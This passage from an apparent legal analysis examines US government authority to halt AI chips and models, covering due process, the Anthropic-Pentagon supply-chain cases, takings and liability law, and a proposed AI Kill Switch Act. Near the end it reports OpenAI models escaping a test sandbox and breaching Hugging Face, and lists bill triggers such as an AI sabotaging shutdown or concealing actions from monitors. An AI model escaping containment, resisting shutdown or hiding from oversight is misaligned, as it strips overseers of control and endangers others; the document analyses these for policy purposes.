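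In Case B, a company that received a Commerce Department letter telling it to stop its own chips could also argue that ECRA's exemption does not apply, because it covers only functions that officials exercise under that statute and halting domestic computing is not one of them. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) makes a similar argument about a Pentagon procurement law that bars review of actions taken under its authority. Judges would be wary of this argument, because almost any claim that an agency misread its statute can be restated as a claim that the agency acted outside it. The argument would be strongest if the order had no plausible connection to exports.

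### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government acts. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop work at a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public, partly because mine owners could get a prompt hearing afterward. The case is a good precedent for halting chips without warning, but Congress had expressly authorized inspectors to close mines.

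The leading national security case, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), also involved an order to stop work. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon near Navy training airspace. The committee ordered it to stop construction, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. The governing statute, part of the DPA, barred courts from reviewing the President's decision.

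The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the process, and that the government should have told the company about the official action, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to rebut that evidence. The judges did not question the President's view of the danger. The ruling came almost two years after the order, and the company settled in 2015. *Ralls* therefore gives a company procedural rights, but it does not guarantee that the company will get its property back.

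The same court applied this principle in August 2026, when Hesai challenged its placement on the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies." The court required advance notice unless the government could show a particular need for speed, but it left the designation in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. If a court ruled similarly on a halt order, the company would receive a letter of explanation, but the chips would stay off.

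Advance notice is useful because officials can be wrong about the facts. They may have the wrong customer or cluster, or may not know that the operator can stop a single job. In many emergencies they could call the operator to check the facts before sending an order. They would have good reason not to call if the model or a hostile customer might find out and copy the model elsewhere.

### Evidence the company cannot see

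The government will often learn of the danger through intelligence work. When someone challenges a decision made under the section that grants IEEPA's powers, the law allows officials to show classified evidence to the judge privately. The company's lawyers would not see that evidence, so they could not point out that an internet address belonged to someone else or that a log had an innocent explanation.

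Courts have tried to make the use of classified evidence fairer. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the federal appeals court in San Francisco reviewed the Treasury's freeze on an Oregon charity's assets. It held that the Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The charity still lost on this point because the judges concluded that better procedures would not have changed the outcome.

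Judges can also decline to use classified evidence. In January 2025, the Supreme Court relied only on the public record when it upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok. That would be harder for a halt order. The TikTok law was an act of Congress with a long public history, but the only evidence that a model was attacking a power grid might be a classified report from the previous night.

### The Anthropic supply-chain cases

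Anthropic's litigation against the Pentagon is the best current measure of judicial deference, because two courts reached opposite results on nearly the same facts. On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3.

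The Pentagon relied on two statutes with different routes to court. A procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines the risk as coming from an "adversary," and Anthropic could challenge its use in a district court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage or other manipulation by "any person," and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

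In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech, and Lin found that it could not. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance," and in its memorandum the Pentagon had counted the company's statements to the press as part of the risk. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, one of its senior officials wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

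Lin also found that the Pentagon should have given notice first. Its four-page memorandum rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon has installed it, and the government dropped the argument. Lin cited *Ralls* and reasoned that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if the Pentagon had asked. But she rejected the claim that the President's order was ultra vires, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his powers.

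The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential, refusing on April 8 to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges did not decide who was likely to win. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, since it had no apparent way to recover its losses. But they described this as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," and gave more weight to the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war.

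On September 25 the same three judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had sometimes blocked government users' requests. He wrote that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. He also found that notice soon after the decision, with a fair chance to contest it, was enough. The 2018 law allows the Pentagon to delay notice when the need is urgent.

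The two statutes' different wording explains part of the disagreement, since "any person" describes Anthropic more easily than "adversary" does. But the judges also disagreed about the government's motive and the need for urgency, which do not depend on the statute. Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that the designation would not survive in court. They were right about the California case and, so far, wrong about the Washington one, although they were writing about the procurement law and assumed that the Pentagon had not used the 2018 act. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

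On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few such requests. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the docket summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

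### Whether judges defer in an emergency

The Anthropic and tariff cases suggest that judges defer to the government's judgment of danger much more than to its reading of a statute. In February the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that rested on two declared emergencies, but it did not decide whether the emergencies were real. The D.C. Circuit's coal plant ruling likewise depended on what counts as an emergency under the Federal Power Act. In the Anthropic supply-chain case, the majority accepted the Pentagon's judgment about a risk that the statute arguably covered.

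A halt order under IEEPA in Case A would mostly raise questions on which judges defer to the government, such as whether the foreign customer's system was dangerous. The legality of a DPA directive in Case B would depend on whether "allocate" can mean "switch off," and judges would decide that for themselves. The government would have a good chance of eventually losing that argument.

The government could still win at the first hearing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson was on the panel that refused Anthropic interim relief in April, with no recorded dissent, but she dissented from the final ruling in September. The early decision depends heavily on comparing harms, and a judge with one evening to decide would weigh the company's lost revenue against officials' warnings about a dangerous model and the risk that people might die if the chips were wrongly allowed to restart. Most judges would leave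 the halt in place for at least a few days unless the government's evidence was plainly weak.

A company's best chance at that stage would be to show that the order was broader than the danger required. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer took this approach at the May argument, contending that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude instead. The argument did not persuade the majority, but it should work better against a halt order that shuts down a whole building because of one customer, since the judge could let the other customers' chips run again while keeping the suspect job off.

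### What a halt costs before the first ruling

This timeline assumes a halt of 10,000 accelerators that rent for $3 per chip per hour, or $720,000 a day in total. Real cases show how long each stage can take.

| Time since the order | Stage | Rent lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | An emergency hearing. The steel companies got one the morning after Truman's order, and the judge refused to intervene | $360,000 |
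| 3 days | A Monday hearing on an order that arrived on Friday evening | $2.2 million |
| 18 days | The Commerce Department lifted its June controls on Anthropic's models before any judge had ruled | $13 million |
| 22 days | A judge blocked the steel seizure, and an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day | $15.8 million |
| 27 days | Judge Lin blocked the February 27 actions against Anthropic | $19.4 million |
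| 206 days | The D.C. Circuit ruled on the March 3 designation | $148 million |

Lost rent is the smallest part of the harm if the chips serve the public. A hospital or bank that depends on an AI service may have no substitute ready, and its losses begin within minutes. Halting a training run does less harm, because developers regularly save copies of their progress and can usually resume from the latest one. The scale of the order matters even more. Halting a million accelerators for three days would cost $216 million in rent alone, probably before any court had held a full hearing.

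A court may also never rule on a short halt. Once the government withdraws its order, the case can become moot, meaning the judge has nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that are too brief to litigate and likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. A cloud company halted twice could probably use that exception, but one halted once for a weekend might be left with only a claim for money.

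## Who bears the cost of a wrongful halt

A seven-day halt of 100,000 accelerators would cost about $46 million in lost rent, based on 16.8 million idle chip-hours at $2.74 each. That was the mid-October price of renting an Nvidia H100 in an index of neocloud transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the median advertised price of $3.53 across 36 listings, the loss would be $59.3 million. The transaction price is the better measure because it reflects what customers paid, though newer chips generally rent for more than the H100.

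The operator would save only about $1.4 million on electricity for the week, assuming each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and power costs $60 per megawatt-hour. The total harm would be much larger than the rent, because customers rent chips to earn more than they pay in rent.

Suppose the operator stopped the chips because of a federal order, its customers owe nothing for the week, and the order turns out to be a mistake. Officials may have been wrong about the facts, because the model they feared was harmless, or about the law, because the statute did not authorize the order. Insurance probably would not help, since standard business policies cover lost income only after physical damage. The operator could try to recover the $46 million from the government, and its customers could try to recover their own losses from the operator.

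### When a shutdown is a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Owners with large claims sue in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. They have six years to file, a judge decides without a jury, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. The operator would have to show that the halt was a taking, and most claims would probably fail on that point. It would not have to show that the halt was a mistake, because the government must pay even for a taking that was wise.

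The closest precedent is the War Production Board's 1942 order that closed nonessential gold mines for nearly three years. The owners sued, and the trial court ruled that the government had to pay them. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) because the Board had only forbidden the owners to operate and had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines or their equipment. Justice Harold Burton wrote in the Court's opinion that temporary economic restrictions were a small burden compared with what war demands of soldiers. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the owners were no better off than if the government had taken physical possession.

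The result was different when the government ran a business itself. In 1943 it seized coal mines to avert a nationwide strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court held that it had taken one company's mine and owed compensation. But the company recovered only the part of its operating loss that the government's management had caused, mainly through a wage increase.

Under these cases, an order telling an operator to leave its chips idle resembles the gold mine order, and the operator would probably recover nothing. If federal officials took over the data center and ran it for their own purposes, they would owe compensation. The government can therefore avoid paying by keeping the chips idle instead of using them. This is hard to defend as policy, but it follows from the Court's emphasis on possession.

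An operator could argue that *Central Eureka* depended on the war. Outside wartime, courts usually judge restrictions on the use of property by the test in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which considers the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. After a one-week halt, the operator's claim would be weak on the first factor. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a week is about 0.4 percent of it, and the operator can use the chips again afterward. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. The operator would have a much stronger claim if a peacetime halt lasted long enough to make the chips obsolete.

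### Emergencies, evidence and foreign customers

The government would also argue that it owes nothing for measures against an immediate danger. *United States v. Caltex* (1952) arose after the Army blew up oil companies' terminals in Manila as Japanese troops approached. The Army paid for the fuel it used or destroyed but not for the terminals, and the Supreme Court upheld that refusal by seven votes to two. The Court relied partly on an old rule that officials need not pay the owner of a house they destroy to stop a fire from spreading.

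If the Army could permanently destroy a terminal in Manila without paying for it, the government could more easily justify idling chips that an attacker was using. But the danger in Manila was real, and after a wrongful halt the operator would argue that there had been no emergency. It could cite *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), in which the Forest Service had burned a company's timber while fighting wildfires in California. The Federal Circuit let the company's claim proceed, holding that the government must prove an actual emergency and an imminent danger. An official's sincere fear might therefore not be enough if the model had never posed a danger.

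A seizure under a warrant gives the owner even less chance of payment. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), prosecutors kept a wholesaler's prescription drugs as evidence against someone else until the drugs expired. The wholesaler had done nothing wrong, but the Federal Circuit held that it had no takings claim. If agents seized a cloud operator's servers because of a customer's crimes, the operator would be in the same position.

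An operator with a foreign customer, as in Case A, would face an equally unfavorable precedent. In 1992 the government closed Yugoslav offices in a Manhattan building under sanctions, and the landlord lost the rent. The Federal Circuit rejected the landlord's claim in *767 Third Avenue Associates v. United States* (1995), reasoning that anyone who leases space to a foreign government takes the risk that relations will break down. That reasoning fits a company that knowingly rents chips to a foreign state better than one whose foreign customer rented them through an American front company.

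### Whether an unlawful order can be a taking

A court might decide that the halt order exceeded the statute. For many years the government argued that such a ruling would also defeat the claim for compensation, because only an authorized act can be a taking. Justice Black gave this argument some support in *Youngstown* when he noted that earlier cases "cast doubt" on whether owners could recover for property that officials had taken unlawfully.

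The leading recent decision is the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), which arose from the COVID-19 eviction moratorium. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prohibited landlords from evicting certain tenants for not paying rent. The moratorium ended in August 2021, when the Supreme Court concluded that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its authority. Landlords sued for compensation, and the government, which had defended the moratorium as lawful for months, argued that it owed nothing because the order had been unauthorized.

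The Federal Circuit disagreed, holding that an illegal act can still be "authorized" for a takings claim. The act must be fairly chargeable to the government, and it usually is if officials were doing their normal jobs and carrying out a statute in good faith. It is not if they acted outside their duties, or if Congress had explicitly forbidden the act or otherwise made clear that it did not want it. The CDC's job was to prevent the spread of disease, other judges had accepted its reading of the law, and Congress had extended the moratorium by a month.

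Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, arguing that officials who exceed their statutory authority cannot commit the government to pay. The rule that an act must be authorized protects Congress's control over spending, and in his view the majority let an agency create a large debt that no law permitted. The majority replied that Congress had known about the moratorium and appropriated more than $46 billion for rental assistance.

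The older cases that the two sides debated show how the rule would apply to a halt:

- **DPA directive.** The Commerce Department's job includes allocating industrial resources. If it sincerely read "allocate" to include a shutdown and a court later disagreed, the order would probably still count as authorized. The court took the same approach in *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998), which concerned officials who had denied a drilling permit because of their reading of a statute.
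- **Section 706 without a threat of war.** In *Sun Oil Co. v. United States* (1978), a statute allowed the government to suspend certain operations only in a war or special national emergency, and neither existed. The Federal Circuit counts this among the cases in which Congress had ruled the act out. Closing a wire facility without the required proclamation looks similar.
- **IEEPA without a foreign threat.** The statute states that the President's powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose" than to deal with the declared foreign threat. The government could call this an explicit prohibition and refuse to pay in Case B.
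- **An order from the wrong official.** In *United States v. North American Transportation & Trading Co.* (1920), an Army general took a company's land before the Secretary of War, who alone had the power, approved it. The government owed nothing for what the general had done before the approval. If an official ordered the 100,000 chips stopped a day before the President signed the necessary order, the operator could lose any claim to that day's $6.6 million.

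Perversely, under this rule, the more flagrantly officials break the law, the weaker the owner's claim to compensation becomes. A vote in Congress against the government's action can also weaken the claim. In *NBH Land Co. v. United States* (1978), owners could not recover for a proposed expansion of a military base that Congress had twice rejected. If Congress voted against authorizing a halt of AI chips and the President ordered one anyway, the government could cite that vote as a reason not to pay.

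*Darby* alone would not be enough for the operator to recover the $46 million. Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Issues Important Takings Decision on Eviction Moratorium* explains that the court found the landlords had described a physical taking because the order made them leave nonpaying tenants in their buildings. A halt order does not make the operator let anyone onto its property. *Darby* removes one of the government's defenses, but the operator would still have to distinguish its case from the gold mine case.

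The landlords' case also shows how slowly compensation comes. Duane Morris' *Landlords Can Pursue Takings Claims Against U.S. Government for COVID-Era Eviction Moratorium* (2025) reports that the Federal Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling on June 6, 2025. Almost five years after the first moratorium order, the landlords had established only that their suit could proceed, and they still had to prove their losses. If the operator won, it would at least receive interest, which courts treat as part of just compensation.

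### What section 706 pays for

Section 706 of the Communications Act has its own compensation clause, but that clause does not cover closures. As codified in the U.S. Code, subsection (d) lists the power to close a wire facility and remove its equipment separately from the power to let a federal department use or control it, and provides "just compensation to the owners" only for use or control. The payment procedure in subsection (e), also in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, likewise refers to compensation for "such use or control."

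Under that procedure, the President decides how much the government owes and asks Congress to appropriate it. An owner who thinks the figure is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. If officials took control of the data center for a week and the President set compensation at $40 million, an operator who wanted $46 million would receive $30 million and could sue for the other $16 million. If the President instead closed the facility without taking control of it, the operator would receive nothing under the section and would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment.

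A lawyer could argue that Congress would not have let the government remove a company's equipment without paying for it. Removal is ordinarily a physical taking, and the Constitution requires payment for a taking whether or not the statute mentions it. The argument is much weaker for a closure that leaves the machines in place.

### Suing over careless officials

The operator might instead argue that the officials were careless. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for wrongs by its employees when a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the wrong occurred. The claimant must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and can sue if the agency denies it or does not decide within six months.

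The Act's most important exception here is the discretionary function exception, which bars claims over decisions that involve judgment and rest on policy considerations, even if the official abused that discretion. Deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to justify stopping 100,000 chips is that kind of decision. The same provision bars claims based on an employee carrying out a statute or regulation with due care, even if the statute or regulation is invalid. Another exception bars claims for interference with contract rights, which an operator would naturally bring over an order to cut off its customers. Another generally bars claims over law enforcement officers' detention of property, which would cover seized servers.

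*Martin v. United States* (2025) involved the kind of mistake that could still give the operator a claim. In 2017 an FBI team looking for a gang member broke into the wrong house in a suburb of Atlanta, set off a stun grenade and held the family at gunpoint. The agent in charge had relied on his GPS. The court of appeals ruled against the family, partly because it thought the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, gave the government a defense. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defense. But it held that a provision allowing some claims over law enforcement violence does not override the discretionary function exception, and it told the lower court to decide whether the exception covered the raid.

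If agents with a warrant for one building cut the power in another, the operator could argue, as the Martin family did, that going to the wrong address is not a policy choice. Even if that argument succeeded, the operator might recover little of the lost rent. Many states let a business recover income lost through someone else's carelessness only if the carelessness also damaged the business's property, so the operator would want evidence that the sudden loss of power had ruined equipment or data. The Act also excludes claims that arise in foreign countries, which would rule out most suits in Case C.

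Since the operator would probably recover little from the government, it could more easily show the irreparable harm that an early injunction requires.

### Whether customers can sue the operator

The operator's customers may have lost far more than the rent on the chips. A company that missed a product launch because its chips were off for a week might prefer to sue the operator, which promised the service, rather than the government, which has many legal defenses. Cloud contracts usually excuse a provider that follows a legal order and limit its liability, but customers with large contracts sometimes negotiate stronger protections. Whether a statute protects the operator depends on which law the government used to order the halt.

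| Law | Whom it protects | If a court later invalidates the order |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(a)(3) | Anyone who acts in good faith under the act or an order | Probably still protects them |
| DPA, section 707 | Anyone who complies with a rule, regulation or order under the Act | Expressly protects them |
| ECRA | Nobody | Ordinary contract law applies |
| Section 706 | Carriers that follow a priority order | The section does not address this |

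IEEPA's protection has two parts. Complying with an order discharges the company's duty to its customer to the extent of the compliance. The act also bars liability in any court for acts or omissions "in good faith" in reliance on the act or an order under it. This second part is broader and should protect an operator that obeyed an order that looked valid. It might also protect one that honestly misunderstood the order and closed too many accounts. An operator that used the order as an excuse to drop an unprofitable customer would not be acting in good faith.

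Section 707 of the DPA protects a company from damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance, and it does not mention good faith. It expressly applies even if a court later declares the order invalid, which matters for a halt order because the government's reading of "allocate" may well lose in court. Section 707 is permanent, so the protection would outlast the Act's main powers if Congress let them expire.

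ECRA has no such clause, which is a gap now that the Commerce Department has used export controls to take AI models offline. An operator that stopped chips after receiving an "is informed" letter would have to rely on its contracts and on general contract law. For sales of goods, section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, excuses a seller that complies in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. Courts apply a similar rule to services. But both rules excuse a company only from obligations that the order made impracticable. After the June 2026 letter, an American customer of Anthropic could have argued that the order covered only foreigners, and Anthropic would have had to show that it had no practical alternative to cutting off everyone.

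### Immunity and reimbursement

A company with immunity may still lose money. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), two chemical companies asked the government to reimburse their costs from lawsuits over Agent Orange, a herbicide they had made for the military during the Vietnam War. The government had used the DPA to compel production and had dictated the formula. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled in 1984 for $180 million. The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the government did not have to pay. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that section 707 of the DPA provides "immunity, not indemnity," meaning that it gives a company a defense against lawsuits but does not oblige the government to cover the company's legal bills or a settlement.

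An operator that obeyed a halt directive would therefore bear the $46 million and its legal costs even if it defeated every customer's claim. It would also bear the cost of any settlement it made to keep an important customer. If Congress authorized it, the government could promise in a halt agreement with cloud companies to cover such losses. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, similarly lets certain agencies promise to indemnify defense contractors against unusually hazardous risks.

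### Requests without a written order

The immunity is less certain if the government only asks. The main precedent favoring companies is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered about 90 airliners late because the government was pressing it and its suppliers to put military work first. Much of that pressure came through phone calls and meetings, without formal priority orders. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but the federal appeals court in New Orleans reversed. It reasoned that the government had long obtained voluntary cooperation by keeping its formal powers in reserve, and that a company should not lose its protection for cooperating without waiting for a formal order.

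A cloud company that stopped a customer's chips after a call from the Pentagon could rely on this decision, but its position would be weaker than McDonnell Douglas's. Everyone agreed that the government could have formally ordered McDonnell Douglas to put military aircraft first. It is doubtful that the government could formally order a halt under the DPA, so it may lack the power to compel what it requested.

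The same court was less generous in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022). Workers and their families had sued a meat company over COVID-19 infections in its plants, and the company argued that it had stayed open at the federal government's direction. The judges found that officials had encouraged the company but not directed it, though the case was about whether the suit belonged in federal court, not about section 707. A careful operator would therefore ask for a written order that names the statute. If the danger was too urgent to wait, the operator could stop the chips under the suspension clause in its customer contract and cite the government's request as evidence that it had acted reasonably.

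### A vendor that disables chips on its own

An operator that stops its own machines faces mainly contract claims. A vendor that remotely disabled chips it had already sold would face much greater legal risk. Nvidia denies that it can do this, but the question of vendor liability would arise if Congress required off switches or a vendor sent a disabling update.

A similar dispute arose in 1990, when the software company Logisticon remotely disabled the cosmetics company Revlon's warehouse software during a disagreement over payment. Revlon said the shutdown held up about $20 million in deliveries over three days. It sued, and the companies settled. A customer with 100,000 idle chips could likewise claim that the vendor had breached the sales contract and wrongfully interfered with the customer's property. The vendor would point to the clause, common in such contracts, that excludes liability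 for lost profits. Courts are often reluctant to enforce such clauses when the seller caused the harm deliberately.

The vendor could also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Its ban on damaging a computer by transmitting a command applies to companies too. The law defines damage to include impairing a system's "availability", so a command that makes chips stop working would qualify even if it did no permanent harm. A victim can sue if its losses in a year reach $5,000, including revenue lost from an interruption in service. The vendor could therefore be liable for the whole $46 million, and anyone who intentionally caused the damage could go to prison for up to ten years.

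The vendor's liability would depend largely on whether the customer had authorized the command. If the sales contract clearly reserved a right to disable the chips in an emergency, and the vendor stayed within its terms, it would have a good defense. A general clause allowing automatic updates would be a weaker defense. In 2018, HP agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle a class action over a firmware update that made some of its printers reject other companies' ink. The customers, whose claims included one under the hacking law, argued that they had not agreed to this update, even though they had bought printers that accepted firmware updates.

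A vendor that acted to save lives could plead public necessity, the defense that can protect someone who destroys a house to stop a fire. That defense applies to property damage claims. It is unclear whether it would defeat a contract claim or a claim under the hacking law, and a vendor that was wrong about the danger would have difficulty using it. The hacking law exempts "lawfully authorized" activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so a vendor carrying out an FBI operation under a warrant would be safer than one acting on an official's informal request.

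In Case C, a foreign operator could also sue the vendor in the operator's home country, where courts would have no duty to apply IEEPA's good-faith clause or section 707. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out foreign measures that discriminate against them. A vendor with offices, customers or money in China could therefore have complete immunity in the United States for obeying a lawful American order and still have to pay for the halt.

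## Bills that would create or limit a halt power

Congress could settle many of these questions with a statute written for AI, and two bills pending in December 2026 would each settle some. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. H.R. 7688, the proposed long renewal of the DPA, would narrow an existing power by confining Title I to declared emergencies and disasters.

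### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on July 23. The bill would give the halt power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, which already orders civilian agencies to disconnect dangerous equipment.

The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. A covered system is one developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. At the October rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour, that is about 36.5 million chip-hours, or 15 days on 100,000 accelerators. The Secretary would update both definitions by rule within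 90 days of enactment and every year after.

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop inference (running a finished model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut their systems down completely. The companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. Fifteen days is slow for an emergency, but the Secretary could act without waiting for the report.

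The Secretary could order a halt only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify, provided they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws):

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
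- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The sponsors call this a loss-of-control scenario, and one of their examples is a model that gains unauthorized access to its own weights.

The last two have no minimum level of harm, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. They are also very broad. Read literally, they would cover a chatbot that hid a trivial error from a monitoring tool. The main safeguard, which a judge could enforce, is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

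The Secretary can use the bill's emergency power only after an incident has happened. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system poses a "credible risk of catastrophic harm," according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). But the bill mentions a credible risk only where it describes the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. If intelligence officials learned that a model was likely to escape next week, the Secretary would have no power to stop it until it tried to escape.

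### What the Secretary could order

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The bill does not require an emergency declaration, a foreign connection, a shortage, a threat of war or a judge's prior approval, so an order could go out within hours.

An order could include any of the four actions that companies must be able to take, and it would have no expiry date. The bill also describes milder measures to consider in the rules, such as slowing a model down, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

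The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did), notify users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. CISA would then verify compliance through audits, inspections or other forensic checks, and the Secretary would report to Congress. Preserving the weights makes the halt reversible and keeps evidence for investigators, but the dangerous model would still exist, and someone could steal or restart it.

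A company that violated the emergency provisions would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The Secretary could impose the fine only after notice and a hearing, and the bill includes no prison term. A developer earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would earn more each day than the maximum daily fine. It would be faster to enforce an order by referring the company to the Attorney General, who could sue in federal district court even before a violation occurred.

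A company would have 48 hours after the order to petition the Secretary to reconsider it, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill does not require it to petition the Secretary first, so it could go to court immediately.

The D.C. Circuit would have more room to review such an order than a Commerce Department export letter, because the bill does not exempt the Secretary's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. But the court accepted the Pentagon's view of the risk from Anthropic, and it would probably defer to the Secretary about how dangerous a model was.

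The bill's main legal advantage is that it grants the power explicitly. An order that followed its terms would fall in Jackson's first category and would satisfy the major questions doctrine much more easily than an order based on the word "allocate." But the bill could also weaken the older statutes. It has no clause preserving the government's other powers, so a company could argue that Congress had set the conditions for shutting down an AI model and that officials could not avoid them by using the DPA. If the bill dies in committee, it should matter little in court, because judges give much less weight to inaction than to a vote against a power.

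### The breach at Hugging Face

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to an accident at OpenAI. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had caused a cyber incident during a test of their hacking abilities. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. According to Lieu's office, GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its sandbox, the isolated test environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that the hack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The German broadcaster DW mentions unsubstantiated claims that the episode was a publicity stunt for Hugging Face. OpenAI had little reason to take part in one, since it was admitting that it had lost control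 of its own test.

The bill might not have applied to this incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an environment the models have escaped is no longer controlled. The break-in also happened on another company's network, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to customers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of its evaluation.

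The timing may explain the poor fit. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI announced the breach.

The other example, the June 2026 export order to Anthropic, fits even less well. That dispute was about users getting around a model's safeguards, and nobody had reported deaths or major losses. A model that does what a malicious user asks is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own, so the Secretary might have had no covered incident to cite.

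### Companies outside the bill

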